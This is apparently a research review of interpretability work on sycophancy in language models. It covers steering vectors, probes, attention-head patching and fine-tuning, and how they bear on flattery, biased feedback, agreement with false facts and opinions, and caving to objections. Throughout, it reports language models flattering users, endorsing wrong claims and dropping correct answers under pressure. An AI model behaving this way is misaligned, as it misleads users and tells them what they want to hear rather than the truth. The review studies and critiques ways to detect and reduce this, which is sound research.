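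The praise direction comes from activations at the last token of replies that already contained praise. In Llama 3.3 70B, directions taken two tokens earlier were much less accurate, with the AUROC on arithmetic falling from 0.97 to 0.68. The direction may therefore track whether a reply has flattered the user, rather than what leads a model to flatter them. Steering shows that the direction can affect later words, but not that the model normally uses it to decide whether to praise someone.

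Praise and agreement could also have a common trigger. Suppose a model represents early that the user wants approval, and this leads separately to compliments and to agreement. Increasing the compliments directly would leave agreement unchanged, even though one signal normally starts both. Testing for this would require changing activations while the model processes the user's message, before it produces any compliment or answer. The success of single vectors for "sycophancy" as a whole doesn't show that there is a common trigger, because a vector built from mixed examples can overlap with several separate directions.

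### A vector that reduced both kinds of agreement

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether steering against sycophancy also makes a model less willing to agree with users who are right. Buchan told Llama-3-8B to talk like a friend in a casual conversation. The user stated one side of an issue and asked if the model agreed. In a separate conversation, the user stated the other side.

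Asking about both sides distinguishes sycophancy from a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better, so it seems to prefer books. It agreed with nearly everyone about cats and dogs, whichever they preferred. On seven of the 25 topics, the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, which counted as sycophancy.

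Buchan then averaged the model's activations from before its replies, subtracted the average for agreement from the average for disagreement, and added the result at layer 8. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%, from a baseline of 96%. Across all six settled facts in the test, agreement fell by 20%.

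The activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. But the steering vector overlapped about equally with both subspaces. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable in a model's activations without being usable for steering.

That conclusion may be too strong. Six of the seven sycophantic topics were matters of opinion, while the comparison topics were all facts. The subspaces might therefore separate topics like pets and seasons from topics like planets and vaccines. Random splits can't rule this out because they mix the topics together.

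The gap between 89% and 14% is also hard to interpret, because baselines near 100% can hide large differences in how firmly a model agrees. Suppose its log-odds of agreeing are 2.6 about cats and 8 about the shape of the Earth, which correspond to 93% and more than 99.9%. Subtracting 5 from each lowers agreement to 8% about cats but only to 95% about the shape of the Earth, so the same shift can affect two kinds of agreement very differently.

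The size of the side effect also depends on the prompt. At half the steering strength, agreement with a smaller set of true statements fell from 100% to 97% in the casual conversation, but from 100% to 70% under a neutral prompt. Sycophantic agreement almost disappeared under that prompt even without steering. Mistral-7B barely responded to its own steering vector, so Buchan couldn't test whether the result generalises.

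Buchan's findings don't contradict the steering results in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Buchan used one vector for all agreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues built separate vectors for agreement with right and wrong answers. Layer 8 of Llama-3-8B is also fairly early, and in the early layers of Vennemeyer and colleagues' models, the two agreement directions were nearly the same. A general agreement vector applied there should reduce both kinds of agreement. Buchan's vector was still unselective at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24, so Buchan's experiments didn't usefully test it in the later layers. A direct comparison would need to test both kinds of vector in the same model, at the same layers and on the same questions.

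Agreement with a user who is right also means different things in the two studies. Under the knowledge filter, the model would answer 6 whether or not the user had suggested it. Leaving genuine agreement intact may therefore show only that steering hasn't damaged the model's arithmetic. Preserving agreement is harder when the user knows something the model doesn't.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this harder case by setting 1,000 of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B to zero. They chose weights that contributed to following wrong answers and to caving, while protecting those important for ordinary questions and instructions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the resulting increase in that answer's log-odds fell from 5.59 before the intervention to 3.63 after it. When the model had started with a wrong answer and the user suggested the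 right one, the effect fell from 5.91 to 2.95. The intervention weakened the influence of right suggestions at least as much as that of wrong ones. Neither this result nor Buchan's bears on whether praise is separate from agreement.

### Praise for a person and praise for their work

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues measured excessive praise, such as calling a professor brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18, across 13,200 combinations of users, contributions and prompts. They separated praise for the person ("you're brilliant"), for their effort, and for their work ("that's a strong argument").

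Their formula for warranted praise uses the quality of the contribution, V, and the quality expected from that user, E, both between 0 and 1:

warranted praise = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result within limits, and the other parameters were fitted to human judgements. A correct answer to a simple sum has V = 1. If E is 0.1 for a small child and 0.95 for an engineer, the child exceeds expectations by 0.9 and the engineer by 0.05, so the child's answer warrants more praise.

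On held-out replies, the resulting score separated excessive from warranted praise with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.4 as a judge. Its AUROC was 0.84 against the judgements of two experienced schoolteachers who hadn't helped to develop it. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as excessive depends partly on culture and setting.

Excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3-30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It was much more common when the quality of an answer was open to interpretation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning, 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry.

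Models also varied their praise too little with how much each case warranted. From the tenth of cases that warranted the least praise to the tenth that warranted the most, the estimated amount warranted rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but GPT-5.4's average praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

Most of the excessive praise was for the user's work, often for its supposed insight or nuance. The steering experiment covered little of this kind of praise. Its questions were sums and simple facts, and although some of the praise written into its replies was for the user's question, the score was based on adjectives applied to the user. A model could have one process for flattering people and another for overrating their arguments, so steering the first wouldn't necessarily affect the second.

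### Has anyone tested biased feedback?

Praise for someone's work can sound like biased feedback, since "a strong, nuanced answer" is both a compliment and a verdict. But an intervention that adds the same amount of praise, k, whether the user likes the work or dislikes it leaves the bias unchanged. If L and D are how positive the feedback was in those two cases, then:

(L + k) − (D + k) = L − D

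The compliments in the steering experiment were similarly independent of the answer. Telling the user that they asked an insightful question doesn't change whether the model says 5 or 6. So showing that such compliments are separate from agreement doesn't establish whether a biased verdict is separate from either one.

The clearest success in reducing biased feedback came from changing how replies are selected. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had the open model OpenChat-3.5 write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, with the user saying that they liked or disliked the poem. A reward model then chose the best comment. Choosing from more comments made the feedback more biased. To counter this, they trained a probe on the reward model's activations to give each reply a sycophancy score, S, and subtracted a multiple of it from the ordinary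 reward, R:

adjusted reward = R − λS

Suppose a gushing comment has a reward of 5 and a sycophancy score of 4, while a measured one has a reward of 4 and a sycophancy score of −2. With λ = 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 3 and 5, so the measured comment is selected. Selecting comments this way reduced the gap between feedback on liked and disliked poems.

The experiment shows that a reward model's activations contain information that can be used to reduce biased feedback. It doesn't show what produces the bias in OpenChat, because Papadatos and Freedman only chose among comments OpenChat had already written and never changed its activations.

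The weight-removal experiment by Shapira and colleagues comes closer, because it changed the answering model and then measured feedback. On questions from the datasets used to choose the weights, the rate of giving in to users fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Positive feedback should have fallen too if the same weights drove it.

Praise didn't fall consistently. The average positivity of feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. In both models, feedback became more positive on mathematics and less positive on poems. A system prompt asking the models not to be overly agreeable cut average positivity to 25.3% in Llama and 29.1% in Qwen, so the measure could show a drop. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence of a shared mechanism and left the question open.

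The result is suggestive but limited. The reported percentages are consistent with samples of only 74 mathematical solutions, 28 poems and 22 arguments, so different feedback on one argument would change the score for arguments by 4.5 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues also report how positive the feedback was, but not how much it differed between work the user liked and work the user disliked. Feedback could have become less dependent on the user's feelings while its average positivity stayed the same. They also tried a steering vector, but it barely reduced deference on factual questions, so its inconsistent effects on feedback are weak evidence either way.

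There doesn't yet seem to be a published experiment that changes biased feedback directly and tests whether factual agreement changes too. Part of the difficulty is finding a suitable direction in the model's activations. Subtracting activations for work the user dislikes from those for work the user likes would capture the user's stated opinion as well as any bias in the model's verdict. A better comparison would keep the stated opinion the same and contrast cases where it changed the verdict with cases where it didn't.

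## Is agreeing with a false fact the same as agreeing with an opinion?

A model has to override a fact it learned in training to agree that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria, but it may have nothing to override when it agrees that mathematics is too abstract to be worth learning. This difference is a reason to expect different mechanisms, though the last step could still be the same if both replies come from a general tendency to agree with the user.

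Baez and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for giving in on facts and on opinions, and found them closely aligned in one model and nearly unrelated in another. Pandey (2026) found that the two kinds of giving in share attention heads but not a direction. The two studies contrasted different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

### Giving in on facts and on opinions

Baez and colleagues used conversations with two turns. In the factual set, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion set, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant disagrees or takes a neutral view. GPT-5-mini wrote all of these opening messages. The user then objects with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's plain wrong", and the model under study writes the reply that is evaluated. In the factual set, agreeing with the user therefore involves both accepting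 a false claim and giving in to an objection.

The experiment used 3,000 factual conversations and 3,000 opinion conversations on Google's Gemma-3-12B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a human annotator agreed with 88% of the labels in a sample. A factual reply counted as sycophantic if it accepted that the user was right, and an opinion reply if it endorsed the user's opinion as the model's own. Excluding unclear replies, Gemma was sycophantic in 74% of the factual conversations and 26% of the opinion ones, compared with 34% and 44% for Llama. Gemma was therefore more sycophantic than Llama about facts but less sycophantic about opinions.

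The final dataset had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples for each model and form. Baez and colleagues trained probes on one form and tested them on the other. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Half of each | 0.98 | 0.95 |
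| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half of each | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on either form works nearly as well on the other. In Llama, the probe trained on facts is not much better than chance on opinions.

Llama's combined probe does well on both forms, but this doesn't mean that they share a direction. Suppose that giving in on a fact shifts the activation by a, and giving in on an opinion shifts it by b, with a and b at right angles. A probe that points along a + b then detects both:

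a·(a + b) = |a|² and b·(a + b) = |b|²

Steering gave similar results. Baez and colleagues added the vector for each form of sycophancy at layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama. The table shows how many percentage points the sycophancy rate changed across the steering strengths that left the replies usable.

| Model | Behaviour measured | Its own vector | The other form's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
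| Gemma-3-12B | Giving in on facts | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Giving in on opinions | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Giving in on facts | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Giving in on opinions | 59 | 19 |

The cosine similarity between the two vectors was +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, the two vectors had almost the same effect. In Llama, the vector for the other form of sycophancy had between a third and a half of the effect of the matching vector.

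Each vector also changed the other form of sycophancy, so this isn't a clean double dissociation. The figures give the size of each change but don't show whether it was an increase or a decrease. An earlier abstract by Baez and colleagues described the distinct representations as "causally interfering", so a vector that strengthens one form in Llama may weaken the other, which would fit the slightly negative cosine. Llama's factual vector had only a weak effect even on factual sycophancy, and Baez and colleagues suggest that accidental features of the dataset may be partly responsible.

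They also tested whether treating the two forms separately helps to reduce sycophancy in Llama. With one vector built from both kinds of example, the lowest sycophancy rates were 11% on facts and 14% on opinions. With two vectors at separately chosen strengths, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%.

The gain on opinions looks useful, but some of it may come from trying more settings. Two adjustable strengths allow many more combinations than one, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. The minimums for facts and opinions may also come from different combinations. A fairer test would choose one pair of strengths on some conversations and measure both forms of sycophancy on new ones.

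### What else differs between the prompts

Conversations about facts differ from conversations about opinions in more than the form of sycophancy. A correction of a false claim reads differently from a balanced response to an opinion, and "That's incorrect, and I'm sure of it" is a more natural reply to the correction. Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, length, the wording of the objection and several other features, but a probe could still distinguish factual conversations from opinion conversations almost perfectly in both models.

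Such differences may not have cancelled out when the researchers subtracted non-sycophantic examples from sycophantic ones, because the models' replies determined which group each conversation went into. A model might give in mostly on obscure facts, and mostly on opinions about which it has no leaning. The factual vector would then partly track obscurity, and the opinion vector would partly track the lack of a leaning.

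Suppose that both vectors contain the same sycophancy component s, along with separate accidental components u and v:

w(facts) = s + u

w(opinions) = s + v

If the three components are at right angles and u and v are each twice as long as s, the cosine between the two vectors is:

cos = |s|² / (|s|² + |u|²) = 1/5

The two forms would look nearly unrelated although the model used exactly the same process for both.

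The cosine can also overstate how much of a mechanism the two forms share. Gemma's sycophantic replies often open with a stock apology, such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" Baez and colleagues read the activations after the reply, when the apology was already in the text. If a shared component for the apology is twice as long as the components specific to each form, the same calculation gives a cosine of 4/5, close to the measured 0.84.

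The results from the text classifier described earlier suggest that some of the transfer could come from wording. Its AUROCs were 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Gemma, against 0.88 and 0.84 in Llama. Gemma, whose wording was easier to recognise, also had the more unified directions. Training the text classifier on factual replies and testing it on opinion replies would show how much of the transfer comes from wording.

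Adding the steering vector changed what Gemma wrote, so the shared direction is not only a by-product of the text. But a vector that makes Gemma start with an apology could produce agreement on any subject, because a reply that begins by saying the user is right will probably continue that way. This would be a shared mechanism, but a shallow one that explains little about why the model agreed.

A stronger experiment would use almost the same wording for the factual claim and the opinion. For example, one user could claim that the Danube is the longest river in Europe, which is false, and another that it is the most beautiful. The assistant's first reply and the user's objection could then closely match too. Neither Baez and colleagues nor Pandey used pairs like this.

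### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey compared two tasks to find out whether a model that agrees with a false claim has failed to detect the error, or has detected it and agreed anyway. In one task, the user says what they believe the answer to a trivia question is and asks if they are correct. In the other, the model judges whether an isolated statement is true. The tasks used different trivia so that shared names and places couldn't produce the overlap between the tasks.

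For each attention head, Pandey averaged what it wrote to the residual stream when the claim was wrong, and again when the claim was right. The length of the difference is the head's importance:

importance = |average output for wrong claims − average output for right claims|

Pandey then listed the top K heads for each task, with K equal to the square root of the total number of heads, rounded up. Two random lists of that length would share about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two top-15 lists shared 13. In Llama-3.1-70B, with 5,120 heads, the lists shared 57 of 72 heads. Across twelve models from five companies, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

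Some heads are important for many tasks, so overlap alone proves little. But when Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that didn't involve correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 heads to 5, which suggests that many of the shared heads respond to whether a claim is right.

The overlap extends to deliberate lying. In seven models, Pandey compared prompts that told the model to lie with prompts that told it to be honest. Between 25% and 74% of the top heads for this task were also top heads for the sycophancy prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey also measured the causal effect of 275 individual connections on the sycophancy and true-or-false tasks, and the two sets of effects correlated at 0.99. Results were similar in Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters.

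Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on true-or-false statements, which went from 69% to 70%. This suggests that the heads help prevent sycophancy in this model, apparently by carrying a signal that the user is wrong. Other heads can promote sycophancy. Chen and colleagues reduced agreement by silencing early heads that carry the user's stated answer.

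Pandey concludes that models register the error and agree anyway, but the flat accuracy score complicates this. If the shared heads supply the judgement that a statement is false, silencing them should also have hurt performance on the true-or-false task, where accuracy had plenty of room to fall. Perhaps other components can take over on that task. Or perhaps the heads respond to false statements but the model doesn't need them to make the judgement, in which case the two tasks share heads but not the part of the computation that decides the answer.

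The effect of silencing the shared heads also varies between models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false claim before the heads were silenced, and silencing them lowered its agreement by 61 points. One explanation is that the heads carry information about whether the claim is right, and without it a model gives a default answer, which differs between models.

### Recognising the user's error and recognising its own

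In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found less in common between sycophancy and falsehood. They trained probes to separate true from false statements of five kinds, including definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. The probes transferred well from one kind to another. But in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on a single kind of statement had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic answers to science and mathematics questions, where 0.5 is chance.

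Pandey, by contrast, trained probes on the sycophancy prompts and tested them on true-or-false statements. The AUROCs were 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey's explanation is that a probe trained on the whole residual stream picks up task-specific features, which hide the part the tasks share. But Pandey's figures also come from logistic regression on the residual stream, so this can't be the full explanation.

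A more likely reason is that the studies labelled different things as false. Pandey's probes use activations from before the model answers to detect whether the user's claim is wrong. Ying and colleagues used activations recorded while the model answers to test whether its own answer is sycophantic. They paired cases where the model switched to the user's wrong answer with cases where it kept its original one. A model might represent the user's claim as false without representing its own agreement as an ordinary false statement.

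In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation for caving. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards truthfulness made answers more accurate but did little to stop the model from dropping correct ones. Steering against caving reduced it somewhat, with little effect on accuracy. The two directions shared about a third of their top 32 heads, but the average cosine between them within heads was −0.22. Pandey attributes the limited overlap to differences in prompt format, since a single question and a conversation with an objection are very different inputs.

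### Sharing heads without sharing a direction

Pandey then tested claims with no correct answer, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, some heads ranked near the top for all three tasks: agreeing with false claims, judging statements and agreeing with opinions. Pandey reports that this overlap was 51 to 1,755 times what chance would produce.

Those multiples sound more impressive than the counts behind them. For three lists of K heads drawn at random from N, the expected number in common is:

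K³ / N²

In Gemma-2-2B, chance alone would give an overlap of 15³ / 208², or about 0.08 attention heads. The actual overlap was 4 heads, 51 times higher but still only 4 of 15. Larger models shared more heads, with 23 of 34 in Qwen3-8B and 29 of 72 in Llama-3.3-70B.

Even so, the opinion direction was nearly at right angles to the factual one. The top heads' outputs for judging statements were more closely aligned with their outputs for agreeing with false claims, with average cosines of 0.43 to 0.81.

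Two tasks can share heads without sharing directions, because the vector a head writes depends on the information it has collected from earlier tokens. Suppose a head's output shifts by (3, 0) when a factual claim is wrong, and by (0, 2) when the model is about to agree with an opinion. Pandey's measure of importance uses the length of the shift and ignores its direction, so the head scores 3 on the first task and 2 on the second. That may put it near the top of both rankings, even though the two shifts are at right angles.

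In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain and colleagues report another case where forms of sycophancy have both common and separate parts in a model. The abstract describes their three modes of sycophancy as relying on distinct attention circuitry, but in the detailed results all three rely on a largely shared set of attention heads, and only the mode driven by warmth uses specialised ones. The modes also share a large common direction and differ in smaller components, so the choice isn't always between one direction and several.

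It is still unclear whether the shared heads help cause opinion conformity. Pandey silenced the heads common to all three tasks and measured agreement with opinions in four models. In Llama-3.3-70B, agreement fell by 6.5 percentage points from 27%. Llama-3.1-70B showed no clear change. Qwen3-8B agreed every time, with or without the heads. Gemma-2-2B also started near the maximum, at about 94%, and its rate barely changed, although its logits shifted towards agreement.

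Gemma's 53-point rise in agreement on facts is hard to compare with its lack of movement on opinions, because Pandey silenced 13 heads in the factual test and only 4 in the opinion test, and agreement on opinions had little room to rise. A useful test would silence the same heads in both cases and include opinions that the model agrees with about half the time.

### Training changed the behaviour more than the heads

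Meta built Llama-3.3-70B from the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B but changed the later training. Pandey found that agreement with false claims fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 of 72 to 51. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one.

Pandey takes this to mean that training changed how the model uses the error signal but left the signal in place. The larger effect of removal fits that reading, because removing the signal should affect a model more if it relies on the signal more. But removal brought the newer model's rate only to about 30%, below the older model's starting rate of 39%, so some of the improvement must come from something other than this one direction.

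Meta's update probably changed many things at once, so Pandey also ran a smaller, controlled experiment. It used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In each pair, the preferred reply corrected a user who was wrong or agreed with one who was right. Agreement with false claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B.

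Probes fitted to the sycophancy prompts transferred to true-or-false statements about as well after the models were trained as before. The AUROC went from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. As a control, Pandey trained the same models on pairs with shuffled preferences, and transfer didn't change in that case either.

The heads also persisted when training made a model more sycophantic. Zephyr-7B, which other developers trained from Mistral-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral-7B, but the ranking of heads was almost the same. In a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B without any post-training, 7 of the top 15 heads already overlapped. The error signal therefore seems to come from learning to predict text, while later training affects whether the model acts on it.

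Ying and colleagues found that truth probes were worse at detecting sycophantic answers after post-training. Their AUROC was 0.74 in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the corresponding chat models. Both findings can hold if post-training preserves the signal that the user is wrong but changes how the model represents its own agreement.

In Pandey's data, agreement with contested claims fell from around 60% in Llama-3.1-70B to 27% in Llama-3.3-70B. Agreement with false facts fell much more. This could reflect a shared mechanism, but Meta's new training data may have discouraged both kinds of agreement separately.

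### Why the two studies don't conflict

Two studies that seem to conflict built their directions from different contrasts. Pandey found the directions for agreeing with false facts and agreeing with opinions at right angles in every model tested, while Baez and colleagues found them almost parallel in Gemma-3-12B.

| | Baez and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Factual direction | The model gives in, or holds its position | The claim is wrong, or right |
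| Opinion direction | The model gives in, or holds its position | Agreement, or disagreement, with a contested claim |
| Activations read | After the reply | Before the reply |
| User's pressure | A claim, then a flat objection | A claim only |

In the text, Pandey describes comparing the opinion direction with the factual-correctness direction, but a figure caption refers to the sycophancy direction instead. This discrepancy matters less than it might seem. Pandey built the sycophancy direction by contrasting users who were wrong with users who were right, so the factual-correctness and sycophancy directions both concern whether a claim is correct.

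No answer about pizza toppings is correct, so there is little reason to expect a direction for correctness to line up with agreement about them. The right angle between the two shows that agreement with opinions doesn't simply reuse the model's signal for falsehood. Agreeing with an opinion and agreeing with a falsehood could still share a mechanism, because a general tendency to give in could also be at right angles to correctness.

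A single model could produce both sets of results. Before answering, it might represent the user's factual claim as wrong, and represent something different about an opinion. A common process might then produce agreement from either representation, and that process would show up in activations taken after the reply. Testing this would require both kinds of contrast in the same model, at the same tokens and on the same prompts.

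### The line between facts and opinions

A model's behaviour doesn't always follow the distinction between facts and opinions. In Buchan's two-sided test, Llama-3-8B had a stable preference on some opinion topics, such as books and films, but agreed with both sides of a common misconception about sugar. Buchan scored each topic by the lower of the two agreement rates, so a model that agreed with 90% of cat lovers and 80% of dog lovers would score 80%.

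This score predicted how much steering would reduce agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Some of the correlation is built in, because a model that already rejects one side of a topic has less agreement for steering to reduce. But the effect of steering may also depend on how firm the model's position is, and facts and opinions may differ mainly because models tend to have firmer positions on facts. If so, an experiment that compares well-known facts with trivial opinions could appear to show two mechanisms when only firmness differs.

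Buchan's formula overestimated the effect of steering on one topic, the ethics of zoos. The model agreed with most users on either side of the question, so the formula predicted that steering would cut its agreement by 72%, but the actual drop was 24%. Buchan suggests that the model may have a trained value on this topic that produces behavior resembling sycophancy. Agreement with users on both sides therefore doesn't identify the cause.

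Opinion conformity may also involve more than one process. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) independently varies whether users state a political opinion and whether they give an identity, such as a party label. When users give only an identity, the model has to guess what such a person would think before it can move towards that view. An intervention that disrupted this guess could stop conformity to an identity but leave conformity to a stated opinion intact.

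### What follows from a difference between models

If the results of Baez and colleagues hold up, giving in on facts and giving in on opinions share a direction in some models but not in others. For praise, by contrast, Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern of angles in all five models they examined.

One model of each kind is too few to show which is typical or what causes the difference. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B differ in size, architecture, training data and post-training. Each model also wrote its own replies, so the datasets differed. Comparing several sizes and training stages within one family would narrow down the cause, especially if every model processed the same fixed set of replies.

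Until someone does that, a result from one model is weak evidence about another. A developer who built a vector from factual conversations in Gemma would find that it also reduced agreement with opinions. If the developer used the same method on Llama and measured only facts, they could easily miss that much of the agreement with opinions remained.

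## Is caving to "Are you sure?" the same as following a wrong answer the user states?

If a user says that the Berlin Wall fell in 1991, the model can adopt that answer, but if the user only asks "Are you sure?", a model that gives in has to find another answer itself. Experiments on small open models suggest that the two kinds of pressure work partly through different attention heads. Researchers have traced the effect of a stated answer in some detail, but they know much less about objections that don't suggest an answer, and less still about error mimicry.

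### How a stated answer takes effect

Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B four-choice science questions in three versions. The plain prompt contains only the question, and in their example the model correctly chooses (D), helium. The deceptive prompt adds that the user believes the answer is (B), and the model switches to (B), hydrogen. The label-swapped prompt includes no user opinion but swaps the letters for helium and hydrogen, and the model correctly switches to (B).

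The label-swapped prompt is a control. If patching part of the model from the plain run restores (D) in both of the other runs, that part probably helps select answers in general. If it restores (D) only in the deceptive run, it probably handles what the user said.

Chen and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, this had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. In the deceptive run, the effect began around layer 12. The user's claim therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves its answer.

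They then patched individual heads. From layer 17 onwards, a head that mattered in one run usually mattered in the other, with a correlation of 0.85. In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and a few heads mattered only when the user had stated an answer. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads, although the "opinion" is a factual claim. Probes could read the user's wrong answer from these heads' outputs, but could not reliably read the correct answer. By contrast, the heads that Pandey identified respond to whether the user's claim is right.

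The table shows what happened when Chen and colleagues intervened on the opinion heads in three models. They kept only questions on which the model followed the user, so the starting rate was 100%. The last two columns are in percentage points, and the losses are the largest for any single head.

| Model | Still following the user after patching | Best gain in accuracy from silencing one head | Largest loss on plain questions |
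|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 | 5.3 |

Patching changes only what the user's statement altered in a head's output, while silencing removes the head's entire output. Both reduced the behaviour, which is good causal evidence that these heads help produce it. In Mistral and Gemma, more heads contribute to it.

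The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer ("the option the user named") more than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues tested this by copying head outputs from one trivia question to an unrelated one. When they copied the output of a late retrieval head, the model became noticeably more likely to answer the second question with the wrong answer from the first. Copying an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect, as expected if a pointer loses its meaning outside its own conversation.

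Most of this mechanism exists before a model is trained to be an assistant. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B were also among the ten strongest in its base model. But the average effect of the ten was more than twice as large in the finished model (0.116 on the recovery scale, against 0.051 in the base model), while the retrieval heads had almost the same effect in both. Later training appears to have made the model more responsive to the user's claim without changing how it looks up answers.

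### Does the user's answer override the correct one?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, had placed the effect of a stated answer later in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an intermediate layer to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. The user's wrong answer became dominant at around layer 19, and they concluded that the user's opinion overrides learned knowledge in the late layers.

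The logit lens detects an answer only once it is in the form the output step uses, so it misses the user's claim arriving earlier. Wang and colleagues' curves also show that the model never strongly prefers the correct answer once the user has stated a wrong one. "Override" may therefore be the wrong word, since the claim seems to redirect the search before the model has retrieved an answer.

Their patching experiment doesn't show where in the model the effect arises either. Putting activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse raised it to 47%. But they patched layer 32 of a 32-layer model, which copies an almost finished answer from one run into the other, regardless of how the model produced it.

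Wang and colleagues also found that, across seven models, wrong answers introduced with "I believe" produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average than those introduced with "they believe". Saying that the user was a beginner or a professor made little difference.

### When the user objects without proposing an answer

In a two-turn version of their experiment, Chen and colleagues had the user respond to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right," followed by either "I believe the answer is (B)" or "Are you sure?" The conversations differ mainly in whether the user proposes an answer.

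The table shows how closely the important early heads in Llama matched across settings. The last row compares the content-free objection with the two-turn proposal, and the other rows are comparisons with the original single-turn questions.

| Setting | Correlation of head effects | Heads shared among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions with free-form answers | 0.85 | 8 |
| Wrong answer proposed in a second turn | 0.73 | 8 |
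| Wrong answer described but not named | 0.86 | 8 |
| Objection with no proposed answer | 0.27 | 4 |

The opinion heads work much the same way whether the user states the answer at the start or after the model has replied. They also respond when the user describes hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, so they aren't just copying a word or letter. The timing of the user's pressure therefore matters less than whether it contains an answer.

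Chen and colleagues describe the heads for content-free objections as distinct, but four of the ten are also among the ten heads for following a stated wrong answer. Two random lists of ten from the 544 heads in these layers would share only about 10²/544, or 0.2 heads, on average. Some of the overlap may come from heads that matter in any conversation. Caving and following a stated answer appear to have partly separate circuits in Llama, and results in Mistral were similar.

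Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads specific to objections suppress the model's original answer. In the second turn, probes could decode the correct answer from several of these heads. Patching shows that the heads' outputs contribute to the change of answer, but the researchers didn't disable the heads to test whether the model would then keep its original answer.

Some of these heads also had the opposite effect when the user proposed an answer. Replacing their second-turn output with their first-turn output then pushed the model further towards the user's answer, so the second-turn output must have been helping the correct answer. These heads might be more general than suppression heads. They might track what the model said earlier, and the user's next message might determine whether this helps or hurts the original answer.

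Content-free objections made Llama cave on 38.6% of the questions it knew, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%. Gemma's 12 usable examples were too few to compare heads, although it followed stated answers often enough for the main experiment. These tests favored stated answers, because a question counted if any of its three wrong options changed the model's answer. Even so, an answer stated at the start changed Llama's answer on only 32.8% of questions.

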